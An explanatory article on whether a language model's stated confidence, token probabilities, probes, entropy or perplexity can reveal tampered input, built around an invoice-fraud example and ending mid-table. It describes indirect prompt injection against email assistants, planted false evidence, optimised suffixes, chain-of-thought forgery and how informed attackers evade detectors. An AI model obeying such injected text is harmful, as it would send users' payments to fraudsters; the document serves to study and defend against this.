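# Can a language model's expressed confidence show that its input was tampered with?

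## Confidence signals, tampering and how detection is scored

A large language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by picking one token, adding it to the text and repeating. Companies build assistants on such models that read a user's email, search documents and act on what they find, so anyone who can add text to what an assistant reads can try to steer it. Tampering is any deliberate change to what a model reads, or to its own reasoning text, meant to alter its answer or action. Models also produce signals of how sure they are of an answer. If those signals shifted whenever someone tampered with the input, they would be an easy way to detect tampering.

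Suppose an employee asks an assistant which bank account to pay a supplier's invoice into. The mailbox holds the supplier's old account details and an email from a fraudster, posing as the supplier, that announces a change of bank. The assistant names the new account and says it is 95% sure.

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, showed how an outsider could email a company false bank details for a firm it trusts. An employee who then asked Microsoft's Copilot for that firm's details could get the attacker's instead (Lazzaro, 2024, *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’*). Criminals have since tried similar attacks. In October 2026, the email-security company Sublime Security observed a campaign in which fake invoices for about $88,000 carried invisible instructions for AI agents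 that summarise or act on email (Trent, 2026, *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*). The same month, the security firm Barracuda reported phishing emails that target people and AI assistants at once (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*).

### Three signals and who can read them

The "95%" is the assistant's stated confidence, which *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) calls verbal confidence: a number or a category such as "almost certain" that a model gives when a prompt asks for one. Any user can ask for it, including the employee about to pay the invoice. The model writes it token by token, like the rest of the answer, and it is not obvious how the model arrives at it. The paper describes two possible accounts. Under a first-order account, stated confidence is a readout of the same probabilities that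 produced the answer. Under a second-order account, the model separately evaluates how well the answer fits the question, and could detect an error even after committing to it. The second-order account is the only one of the two in which stated confidence could reveal a problem that the answer's own probabilities miss.

Token probabilities are the numbers the model gave to each token as it wrote the account number. An account number spans several tokens, so somebody has to combine them. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, takes the mean:

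$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer and $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose the account number takes four tokens, the old and new numbers differ from the first token on, and the model gives the first token of the new number a probability of 0.60. It then copies the remaining digits from the email, giving each remaining token 0.99. The mean probability is 0.89, but the probability of the whole number, which is the product of the four, is only 0.58. The mean hides the model's uncertainty at the first token, and would hide it more if the account number were longer.

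Access to these numbers varies by model. Anyone running an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, can compute the full set of probabilities at every step. Kumaran and colleagues note that most deployed models do not expose them. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Create chat completion*, customers can request log probabilities for the tokens the model outputs, with at most 20 candidates per position, though support varies between models, particularly among newer reasoning models. In July 2025 Microsoft listed the feature as unsupported for the OpenAI reasoning models it hosted. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page lists the same request as "ignored" in the interface that lets developers call its Claude models with OpenAI's software. The evidence for Google's models is one developer's complaint, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*,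 that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log probabilities, while the older 2.5 Flash did.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes as it processes text. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, use about the simplest kind. They take the activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ from one layer, after the model has read its input and before it writes anything, and compute

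$$z = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training on labelled examples sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the offset $b$. The output $p$ is the probe's estimate of the probability that the example belongs to the positive class. In the invoice case, $p$ would be available before the assistant had named any account.

The meaning of a probe's score depends on the labels used to train it. Dong and colleagues label an example positive when the latest tool output contains an injected attack, so their probe estimates whether an attack is present. Other researchers train probes to estimate whether an answer is true, which *When Words Fall Short* (2026) groups with methods of confidence estimation. The planted email could score high on an attack probe without changing a truth probe's score, or the reverse. Both kinds of probe require access to the model's activations.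 Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, call this white-box access and consider it realistic for a company that runs an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model also has it, but the employee and a business that rents a closed model do not.

### Entropy and perplexity

Next-token entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

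$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{V} p_i \ln p_i$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $p_i$ the probability of token $i$. Natural logarithms give a result in nats. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), on machine translation, uses base-2 logarithms and so gets bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, work an example with the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which carries over to the invoice. At the point where the assistant must commit itself, let the new account's first token have 0.6, the old account's 0.3, and a word that would open a warning 0.1. Then

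$$H = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 \approx 0.90 \text{ nats.}$$

The most that three options can give is $\ln 3$, about 1.10 nats, so the model is well short of a firm choice. Now let the fraudster write a more convincing email, which moves the probabilities to 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01:

$$H = 0.030 + 0.078 + 0.046 \approx 0.15 \text{ nats.}$$

Entropy doesn't depend on which token has the 0.97 probability. It is 0.15 whether the assistant has settled on the fraudster's account or the real one. Pesaranghader and Li say more generally that entropy misses false statements that a model makes with high certainty.

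Outsiders can sometimes approximate entropy. If a closed model returns its top few candidates, they can estimate it from those. If the model returns none, they can ask the same question several times, group the answers by meaning and compute the entropy over the groups, which is called semantic entropy. For example, if four answers name the new account and one names the old, the semantic entropy is 0.50 nats.

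Perplexity concerns text that already exists. For a passage of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

If the model gave every token in the passage a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as though the model were guessing among twenty equally likely tokens each time. Fluent, conventional prose scores low and a string of random characters scores very high. Perplexity can therefore be used to score the planted email itself, before anyone asks a question about it. This requires the probabilities of input tokens, but OpenAI's option covers only output tokens. A customer could run the email through a separate open-weight model, but the result would then describe that model, whose knowledge and style may differ. Pesaranghader and Li point out this drawback for entropy.

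Perplexity on the email measures how unexpected its text is, while entropy at the account number measures the model's uncertainty about the answer. Both are computed from token probabilities, but either can be high while the other is low. A polite two-line notice of a change of bank is routine business email and has low perplexity, but it may leave the model either uncertain between two accounts or confident in the wrong one. A genuine remittance slip that a scanner has garbled will have high perplexity even if the account number is legible and nothing else in the mailbox contradicts it. An alarm based on perplexity flags odd text, which a competent fraudster avoids writing. One based on entropy works only if the model detects a conflict and does not resolve it.

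### Calibration and AUROC

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If the answers in one bin average 92% confidence and 75% of them are right, that bin's gap is 0.17.

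Calibration is measured over a whole set of answers, so it is a poor guide to whether a particular input was tampered with. An assistant that answers 1,000 payment questions at 95% confidence and gets 950 right is perfectly calibrated. It is still perfectly calibrated if fraudsters tampered with ten of those questions and all ten are among the 50 errors, even though it was 95% confident in each of those ten wrong answers. How confident the assistant should have been on seeing the email is a separate question, which probability theory can answer and which depends on how often such emails are fraudulent.

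Researchers mostly score detectors with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen tampered input a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1.0. For example, suppose two tampered emails score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The tampered email scores higher in five of the six pairs of one tampered and one clean email, so the AUROC is 0.83. A detector based on confidence gives higher scores to inputs on which the model is less confident, so an AUROC below 0.5 means that the model tends to be more confident on tampered inputs than on clean ones.

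AUROC depends only on how confidence scores are ranked. If an assistant reported 99% confidence on every clean question and 97% on every tampered one, its AUROC would be a perfect 1.0, but an employee who saw "97%" would still pay the fraudster. AUROC also doesn't account for how rare attacks are, which largely determines what fraction of a detector's alarms are false.

The clean inputs used to test a detector matter as much as the tampered ones. A detector that separates the fraudster's email from lunch invitations may be responding only to the mention of bank accounts. A harder test uses matched negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble the attack in position, length or format but lack the malicious request. In the invoice example, a matched negative would be a genuine email from a supplier announcing that it has changed banks.

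### Forms of tampering

Models also make mistakes without an attacker. An assistant tested on English invoices may misread Portuguese ones, or invoices with a new layout. This is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs used to train or test a model and those it now receives. An attacker, by contrast, chooses an adversarial input because it produces the error they want. That input may also be unfamiliar, but it need not be, and an attacker who learns that a filter catches unfamiliar text has a reason to write familiar text. A method that reliably flags unfamiliar inputs may therefore still do badly against an attacker, who can adapt to the defence in a way that distribution shift does not.

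Five forms of tampering matter for confidence.

| Form | What the attacker does | In the invoice case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injected instructions | Writes commands into text that the model processes | Hidden text in the email orders the assistant to replace the supplier's account number |
| Planted false evidence | Supplies a false statement and no command | The email announces a new account |
| Small wording changes | Swaps words or letters while a human reader would see the same meaning | Synonyms and misspellings in a forwarded invoice lead the assistant to the wrong account |
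| Optimised suffix | Adds a string that a program found by trying many tokens and keeping those that made the desired output likelier | The email ends in a line of apparent gibberish |
| Edited reasoning | Alters the model's own working before it finishes | A line claiming that the supplier confirmed the change by phone appears in the assistant's notes |

Inserting instructions into a model's input is called prompt injection. The injection is direct when the instruction is in the user's own prompt and indirect when it arrives through outside content such as an email or web page. Gupta and Tembey explain that prompt injection works because a model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one sequence of tokens, with no hard boundary between them. Bargury's 2024 demonstrations also included an indirect injection. TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections*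 describes how hidden text in an email made Copilot replace one set of bank details with another.

False evidence is harder to classify. The email contains no commands, so a detector that has learned to spot them has nothing to find, and an assistant that reports what a supplier's latest message says is doing its job. The model can suspect the email only by weighing it against something else, such as the older account details or the sender's address.

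Editing a model's reasoning requires a different kind of access from planting text in its input. Dong and colleagues consider an attacker who can plant text in the data that an agent reads but cannot change the agent's instructions or code. Someone who sends an email that an AI assistant reads is in that position. To rewrite the assistant's working notes, the sender would need control over the software that runs it. The sender can, however, write a passage in the style of a model's reasoning and hope that the model treats it as its own, which Gupta and Tembey discuss as chain-of-thought forgery.

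### Exposure and compromise

Three assistants could read the same email with a hidden instruction and respond differently. One names the old account, another does the same but warns that someone is trying to change it through a message in the mailbox, and the third names the fraudster's account. All three were exposed, meaning they read injected text, but only the third was compromised, meaning it followed the injected instruction. Gupta and Tembey count an attack as successful when the response materially follows the injected instruction, and they exclude responses that quote, describe, translate, warn about or refuse it. False evidence contains no instruction to follow, so the counterpart of compromise is giving the answer the attacker wanted.

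The two events can require different levels of confidence. Suppose the assistant sees through the email and names the old account. Its confidence should be high if it is meant to show that the answer is right, but low if it is meant to warn that somebody has tampered with the input. Tamper-sensitive confidence, which falls only when the input has been tampered with, would drop in this case and understate how likely the answer is to be right. A company that wants to quarantine bad emails may accept that, but the employee, who wants to know whether to pay, may prefer a signal that drops only when the attack has worked.

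Experimenters face the same choice when they label their data. Dong and colleagues label whether the model was exposed to tampering, regardless of how it responds. Gupta and Tembey score detection separately for successful and unsuccessful attacks, comparing each group with the same set of harmless inputs.

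## What probability theory and learning theory predict

### Calibration when an attacker picks the input

Calibration describes an average. Let $D$ be a distribution of inputs $x$ with correct answers $y$, let $\hat{y}(x)$ be the model's answer and let $c(x)$ be its confidence. The model is calibrated on $D$ if, for every confidence level $p$,

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\hat{y}(x)=y \mid c(x)=p\,\right]=p.$$

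The probability is over inputs drawn from $D$, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. In the earlier example, the assistant answers 1,000 payment questions at 95% confidence and gets 950 right. A fraudster who finds one of the 50 mailboxes it gets wrong can reproduce the same content as often as he likes, and the assistant will be wrong at 95% confidence each time. If these copies make up a tenth of all questions, accuracy falls to 85.5% without any change to the model, while confidence stays at 95%.

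Language models pick up some calibration in training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models, which have only learned to predict text, are well calibrated about the meaning of their answers, and explains this as a by-product of minimising the training loss. The theory applies only to questions that resemble the training data ("in-distribution" questions).

Statisticians can repair calibration after some distribution shifts. If some inputs become more common but the right answer to each stays the same, they can weight each example by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves that this restores approximate calibration when the ratio is known, and does so in the limit of large samples when the ratio can be estimated well. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), on language models that grade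 other models' work, states that such corrections require the relation between inputs and right answers to stay the same and every input that occurs now to have been possible before. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) covers many shifts at once, without requiring advance knowledge of which will happen, provided that the frequency ratio lies in or near a class of functions chosen beforehand.

An attacker can break every one of these conditions. An optimised suffix is text that ordinary mail never contains, so no finite weight corrects for it. A fraudster can also change tactics after the defender has estimated the ratio. Planted evidence breaks the condition on right answers. When a mailbox contained old account details and two notices of a change of bank, the supplier had usually changed banks. Once enough fraudsters write such notices, the supplier usually hasn't. Reweighting the inputs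 cannot fix this, because the inputs look the same as before.

A forecaster can still be calibrated against an adversary if it gets feedback. In the standard game, the forecaster announces a probability while the adversary picks the outcome, and then each learns what the other did. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026) credits Foster and Vohra with the classical result that the forecaster can keep the expected total calibration error over $T$ rounds to the order of $T^{2/3}$. The average error per round therefore shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/3}$, so playing a thousand times as many rounds cuts the bound tenfold. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) applies a similar approach to language models that may answer "I don't know". The adversary picks each prompt after seeing all earlier exchanges, and the method uses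 feedback from each round to control the error rate among the questions the model answers.

An employee paying invoices gets that feedback late, perhaps weeks afterwards when the real supplier complains. Even with prompt feedback, the guarantee would be of little use for spotting fraud, because a perfectly calibrated assistant can assign the same confidence to a fraudster's email and a genuine one. *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (2024) also describes sequences in which a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated only by announcing probabilities far from the true ones.

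### Sound reasoning from planted evidence

A model that reasons flawlessly can also be confidently wrong. Suppose that one supplier in ten in this situation has really changed banks, and that two emails announce a change. Treat the emails as independent, each with a probability of 0.95 of appearing if the change is real and 0.05 if it is not. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{changed}\mid\text{emails})=\frac{0.1\times0.95^2}{0.1\times0.95^2+0.9\times0.05^2}=\frac{0.09025}{0.0925}\approx0.98.$$

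That calculation is correct, but if a fraudster wrote both emails, it is wrong to assume that they are independent evidence about the supplier.

Now allow a 0.2 chance that somebody planted both emails, in which case they would announce a change whether or not it had happened. The probability of seeing the two emails becomes $0.2+0.8\times0.9025=0.922$ if the supplier has changed banks and $0.2+0.8\times0.0025=0.202$ if it has not. Then 

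$$P(\text{changed}\mid\text{emails})=\frac{0.1\times0.922}{0.1\times0.922+0.9\times0.202}=\frac{0.0922}{0.274}\approx0.34,\qquad P(\text{planted}\mid\text{emails})=\frac{0.2}{0.274}\approx0.73.$$

The best answer is now the old account, at a confidence of 0.66. The size of the drop depends heavily on how common attacks are thought to be:

| Prior chance that both emails are plants | Probability that the account changed | Probability that the emails are plants |
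| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.73 |

A model's confidence in its answer responds to tampering only if the model treats tampering as possible. If it assigns a prior probability of zero to an email being planted, no email can raise that probability. Even with a realistic prior of one in a thousand, a perfect reasoner's confidence would barely change, and it would still pay the fraudster who planted the email.

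When the prior probability of tampering is substantial, more of the same evidence stops helping. At a prior of 0.2, the emails can multiply the odds of a real change by at most five, so the probability of a real change cannot exceed 0.36 however many arrive. A phone call to the supplier's old number, which the fraudster does not control, is much stronger evidence. If the call is as reliable as one honest email, a confirmation raises the probability from 0.34 to 0.91.

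Low confidence is also ambiguous, because honest but vague evidence can produce it without any tampering. For example, a single genuine email that is 4.5 times more likely if the change is real leaves the probability of the change at 0.33. A warning about tampering requires an estimate of the probability that evidence was planted, which is different from confidence in the answer.

How well any system can estimate that number depends on how different planted text looks from ordinary text. Pant and Lohani (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, study the related task of telling trusted instructions from untrusted content inside a model. They relate the lowest achievable error to the total variation (TV) distance between the two sets of internal representations, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.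 If both kinds of text are equally common, that error is $(1-\mathrm{TV})/2$, so at a distance of 0.9 even the best classifier misjudges 5% of cases. However, untrusted content is not necessarily malicious, since it includes emails from genuine suppliers.

### A learner that may abstain

Learning theory offers guarantees that don't require an estimate of how often attacks happen. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) considers a classifier that trains on labelled examples from one distribution and then receives a batch of test inputs that an adversary may have chosen freely. The adversary knows the training data, the classifier and the true labelling rule. The classifier may decline to answer.

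Suppose an invoice is routine if its amount falls between two unknown limits. The training data include routine invoices from $300 to $500 and non-routine ones at $100 and $900. A learner that declines to classify any invoice between $100 and $300 or between $500 and $900 cannot make an error, whatever the adversary sends.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, generalises this idea. It trains a classifier $h$, then searches for another classifier that agrees with $h$ on the training examples but disagrees on many test inputs. It rejects every input on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until no such classifier remains. The true rule is among the classifiers it could find, so if $h$ were still wrong on many accepted inputs, the search would not have stopped. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects new inputs of the same kind.

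With $n$ training examples, $n$ test inputs and probability at least $1-\delta$, both the fraction of test inputs that it gets wrong and the fraction of untampered inputs that it would reject are at most

$$\epsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class of rules can label in every possible way. For $d=10$ and a million examples, $\epsilon^*$ is about 2%.

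The guarantee requires access to the whole test batch. Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten letters and built a test set in which half the images were near-copies of a single misclassified example of each letter. SelectiveNet, a leading abstaining classifier that judges each image separately, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 77% on this set. A simple version of their own method, which learned to tell training images from test images, kept both errors and needless rejections low. Similarly, a mail provider could notice that hundreds of customers had received the same change-of-bank notice, but the confidence of an assistant reading one mailbox cannot reveal this.

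The theorem has several limits when applied to language models. A network with billions of parameters could plausibly have a VC dimension of a billion, and would then need about nine trillion labelled examples to bring $\epsilon^*$ down to 10%. The bound also limits only the fraction of errors in a batch. A 2% bound on a million inputs permits 20,000 errors, which could easily include a single targeted fraud. The theorem also does not limit how many of the adversary's inputs the learner rejects, so an attacker can still cause mass abstention.

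The most serious obstacle is the assumption that one fixed rule gives the right label for each input. Two mailboxes with identical text can have different right labels, depending on who wrote the emails. Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse a setting in which the best rule errs at some rate $\eta$ in both training and testing, and show that no learner can guarantee error and rejection rates both below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. If the best rule errs 2% of the time, for example, no learner can guarantee that both rates are below 5%.

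Assistants usually handle requests one at a time. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a framework for that case, in which an adversary injects inputs into a stream of clean ones and abstaining on an injected input is not penalized. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds on a learner's mistakes and needless abstentions. If the learner knows the distribution of clean inputs, then over a million rounds with $d=10$ it makes at most about 480 mistakes and, on average, no more than two needless abstentions. If it does not know the distribution, and the adversary fixes the injections in advance, mistakes of order $T^{\alpha}$ come with needless abstentions of order $dT^{1-\alpha}$, and for some classes no learner can beat that trade-off. A learner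 therefore does much better when it knows what clean input looks like. This framework still assumes that the right labels follow one fixed rule, so it does not cover planted evidence that changes the meaning of a text.

### Testing for distribution shift

Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the best-fitting rule in a class, which can be intractable even for simple classes. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) sets a weaker requirement by allowing the learner to reject the whole test set. If the learner accepts, its error on that set must be low, and it must accept if the test inputs follow the training distribution. One of the paper's methods compares the averages of the inputs, and of products of their coordinates, in the training and test sets. It rejects the test set if these averages differ and otherwise fits a polynomial to the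 training data.

Their results cover halfspaces, which split the input space with a flat boundary, when the training inputs follow a convenient distribution such as a Gaussian. A linear probe with a fixed threshold is a halfspace in the space of activations, so these results are the closest the theory comes to the detectors that researchers build for language models. But real activations may not be Gaussian, and one planted email hardly changes the averages of a large batch.

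Later work extended the method and found its limits. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first algorithms that reject individual inputs and whose running time stays manageable as the number of dimensions grows, for halfspaces and other basic classes. Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended the results to neural networks, with the fastest running-time guarantee for networks with one hidden layer. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that without assumptions about the training distribution, rejecting whole test sets is computationally as hard as rejecting single inputs. Both are believed to be intractable even for halfspaces, unless the learner can obtain labels for inputs it chooses.

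Agents take many steps, so the useful decision is when to stop. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) describes a method that lets a system act only while a small set of policies, all consistent with its training demonstrations, agree on the next action. The method needs recordings of what an expert encounters in the new environment, but not of the expert's actions. To cover fraud, a company would need records of what a competent clerk sees while working through tampered mailboxes.

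### Detection and robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting a small change to an input and classifying the changed input correctly are nearly equivalent tasks, although detection seems easier. Suppose a detector labels the original input correctly and, for every change up to distance $\epsilon$, either rejects the altered input or still labels it correctly. Then there is a classifier that never abstains and is right for every change up to $\epsilon/2$.

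Given an altered input that the detector rejects, the construction searches everything within $\epsilon/2$ of it for an input that the detector accepts. The original is within that range, so the search succeeds. By the triangle inequality, any input it finds is within $\epsilon$ of the original, so the detector's label for it is correct. A similar construction turns a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ into a detector robust at $\epsilon$.

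If distance is the number of substituted words, a detector that handles any ten substitutions in an invoice could be turned into a procedure that still answers correctly after any five. The procedure is too slow to use, because there are about $2\times10^{31}$ ways to replace five words in a 100-word email with a vocabulary of 50,000 words. But it needs no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power does. A claim of near-perfect detection therefore deserves as much suspicion as a claim of near-perfect robustness.

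Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors of altered images, and 12 implied classifiers far better than any then known. One detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30% at that distance. Most of the evaluations had used fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Tramèr left out detectors with only a reported AUROC, because an AUROC gives no useful bound on worst-case error.

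The theorem requires a measure of distance between inputs that obeys the triangle inequality, and inputs that are close by that measure must have the same right answer. Synonyms and misspellings nearly meet both conditions. But injected instructions can be any length, and changing one digit in an account number may be fraud or a legitimate correction. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about whether prompt injection or planted evidence can be detected.

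*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) limits the computing resources of attacker and defender instead of limiting distance. It proves that every learnable classification task has either a defence that withstands all sufficiently weaker attackers or a single attack that fools all sufficiently weaker defenders without making them flag inputs more often. A side is sufficiently weaker if it has less than roughly the square root of the other side's resources.

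In the proof, the defender flags an input when two models disagree. Disagreement signals an error only if there is a single right answer, and text-generation tasks often have many. Under cryptographic assumptions, the paper constructs a generative task for which neither such a defence nor such an attack exists when the gap in resources is slightly smaller. No fixed model can defend against attacks on this task, but a defender that does further computation after receiving the input can. That computation is separate from the published model, so the proof does not show whether a language model becomes harder to fool by reasoning for longer.

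## Classifiers and question answering under unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers tested confidence as a warning signal on small classifiers years before they tested it on large language models. A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It computes a score $z_k$, called a logit, for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

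$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A classifier's confidence is the highest probability it assigns to any class. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested whether this number alone could be used to detect errors and unfamiliar inputs.

They trained networks on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.97 on MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. It also separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs in an unrelated collection of scenes, with an AUROC of 0.95.

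The confidence values themselves were misleading. The digit classifier was 91% confident on average when given random noise, and 86% confident on average when it misclassified real digits. Confidence still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because it was usually even higher on real digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the misleading values to the exponential in the softmax function, which turns small differences in score into large differences in probability. With two classes, a score difference of 3 gives a confidence of 95%.

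On text, the result depended on how unfamiliar the new text was. A classifier trained on amateur film reviews separated them from product reviews with an AUROC of 0.95. For a program trained on the *Wall Street Journal* to label parts of speech, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets but only 0.61 on blog posts, which are closer to newspaper prose than tweets are. The program's average confidence on the blog posts was 93%.

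*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits this work with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". It also describes the largest softmax probability as a baseline that was still hard to beat five years later.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues measured how calibration changes as the shift grows. They applied 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities to images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). In Criteo, a dataset of 37 million records about clicks on online ads, they replaced a growing share of the categorical values with random ones.

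They compared plain softmax confidence with several remedies. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant $T$ fitted on familiar data. With $T=2$, a lead of 3 gives 82% confidence instead of 95%. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks (here ten) trained from different random starting points, so its confidence falls where they disagree. The expected calibration errors below are the median and upper quartile across all distorted versions of each dataset.

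| Method | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile | Criteo: median | Criteo: upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

Every method got worse as the shift grew. Temperature scaling worked on undistorted and mildly distorted images but failed on more distorted ones, and on the advertising data it was worse than no scaling. The constant $T$ doesn't change with the input, so the same lead in score for the top answer produces the same confidence however unfamiliar the input is. Ensembles did best on images, and five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger group. Ensembles also did best on newsgroup posts, where only their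 entropy was consistently higher on unfamiliar topics.

Researchers still use these tests. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) measures calibration on distorted CIFAR images. It also fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on one set of questions and tests it on three others. Temperature scaling has the same weakness on language models. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that it only partly reduced their overconfidence under distribution shift.

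### Attacks on image classifiers

An adversarial image is a photograph that an attacker has changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it, while a person still sees the same thing. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) reasoned that such images lie away from natural ones, in regions where a network should be unsure. They measured uncertainty with dropout, running each image through the network 50 times with different random parts switched off and recording how much the predictions varied. Their detector combined this variation with a density score, which estimates how close the network's internal representation of the image is to those of training images in the predicted class.

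Across several attacks, the combined detector had an AUROC of 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on photographs of house numbers. The images counted as clean included some with random noise as large as the attacker's changes, so the detector could not succeed just by detecting altered pixels.

However, the uncertainty measure had a serious weakness. When an attack that changes an image in small steps stopped at the first misclassification, the network's uncertainty rose for 83% of CIFAR-10 images. When the attack continued well past that point, uncertainty rose for only 4%. A network tends to be uncertain just past the boundary between two classes, but further in it can be more certain of the wrong class than it was of the right one. The attacker could therefore control whether uncertainty rose by choosing when to stop, although the longer attack made changes more than four times as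 large. The density score did detect the longer attack, falling for 99% of the images.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) then tested ten detectors from seven papers, including both of Feinman's measures. An attacker who knew how a detector worked could evade every one of them. Six did much worse than their inventors believed, even against an attacker who did not know a detector existed. Feinman and colleagues had found that attacks on CIFAR-10 lowered the density score in 70% to 99% of cases, depending on the attack. Under Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, the altered image scored as more natural than the original 80% of the time.

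Dropout uncertainty held up best. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of attacks by an attacker who did not know about it. An informed attacker fooled it 98% of the time, but on CIFAR-10 had to change the images about five times as much. These changes were still too small for a person to see. Carlini and Wagner urged inventors of detectors to test them against informed attackers and to report the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate. Tramèr's 2021 review of 14 detectors suggests that many inventors did not test against informed attackers.

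Part of the trouble lies in what a given measure of uncertainty responds to. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, distinguished ambiguity in the input from ignorance in the model. Suppose a network with dropout runs $T$ times on an image and gives the class probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_T$, with average $\bar p$. The entropy $H(\bar p)$ rises for either reason. The mutual information between the prediction and the network's parameters isolates ignorance by subtracting the average entropy of the individual runs:

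$$I = H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}H(p_i)$$

Suppose a model is run twice on a picture of either a cat or a dog. If both runs give 50% to each animal, the entropy is 0.69 nats and the mutual information is zero, because the runs show the same ambiguity. If one run gives 99% to the cat and the other gives 99% to the dog, the entropy is again 0.69 nats, but the mutual information is 0.64.

Smith and Gal tested both measures on photographs of cats and dogs, again including noisy images among the clean inputs. The following AUROCs are for the dropout network under the smaller of two attack strengths.

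| Attack | Entropy | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast gradient (one step) | 0.43 | 0.56 |
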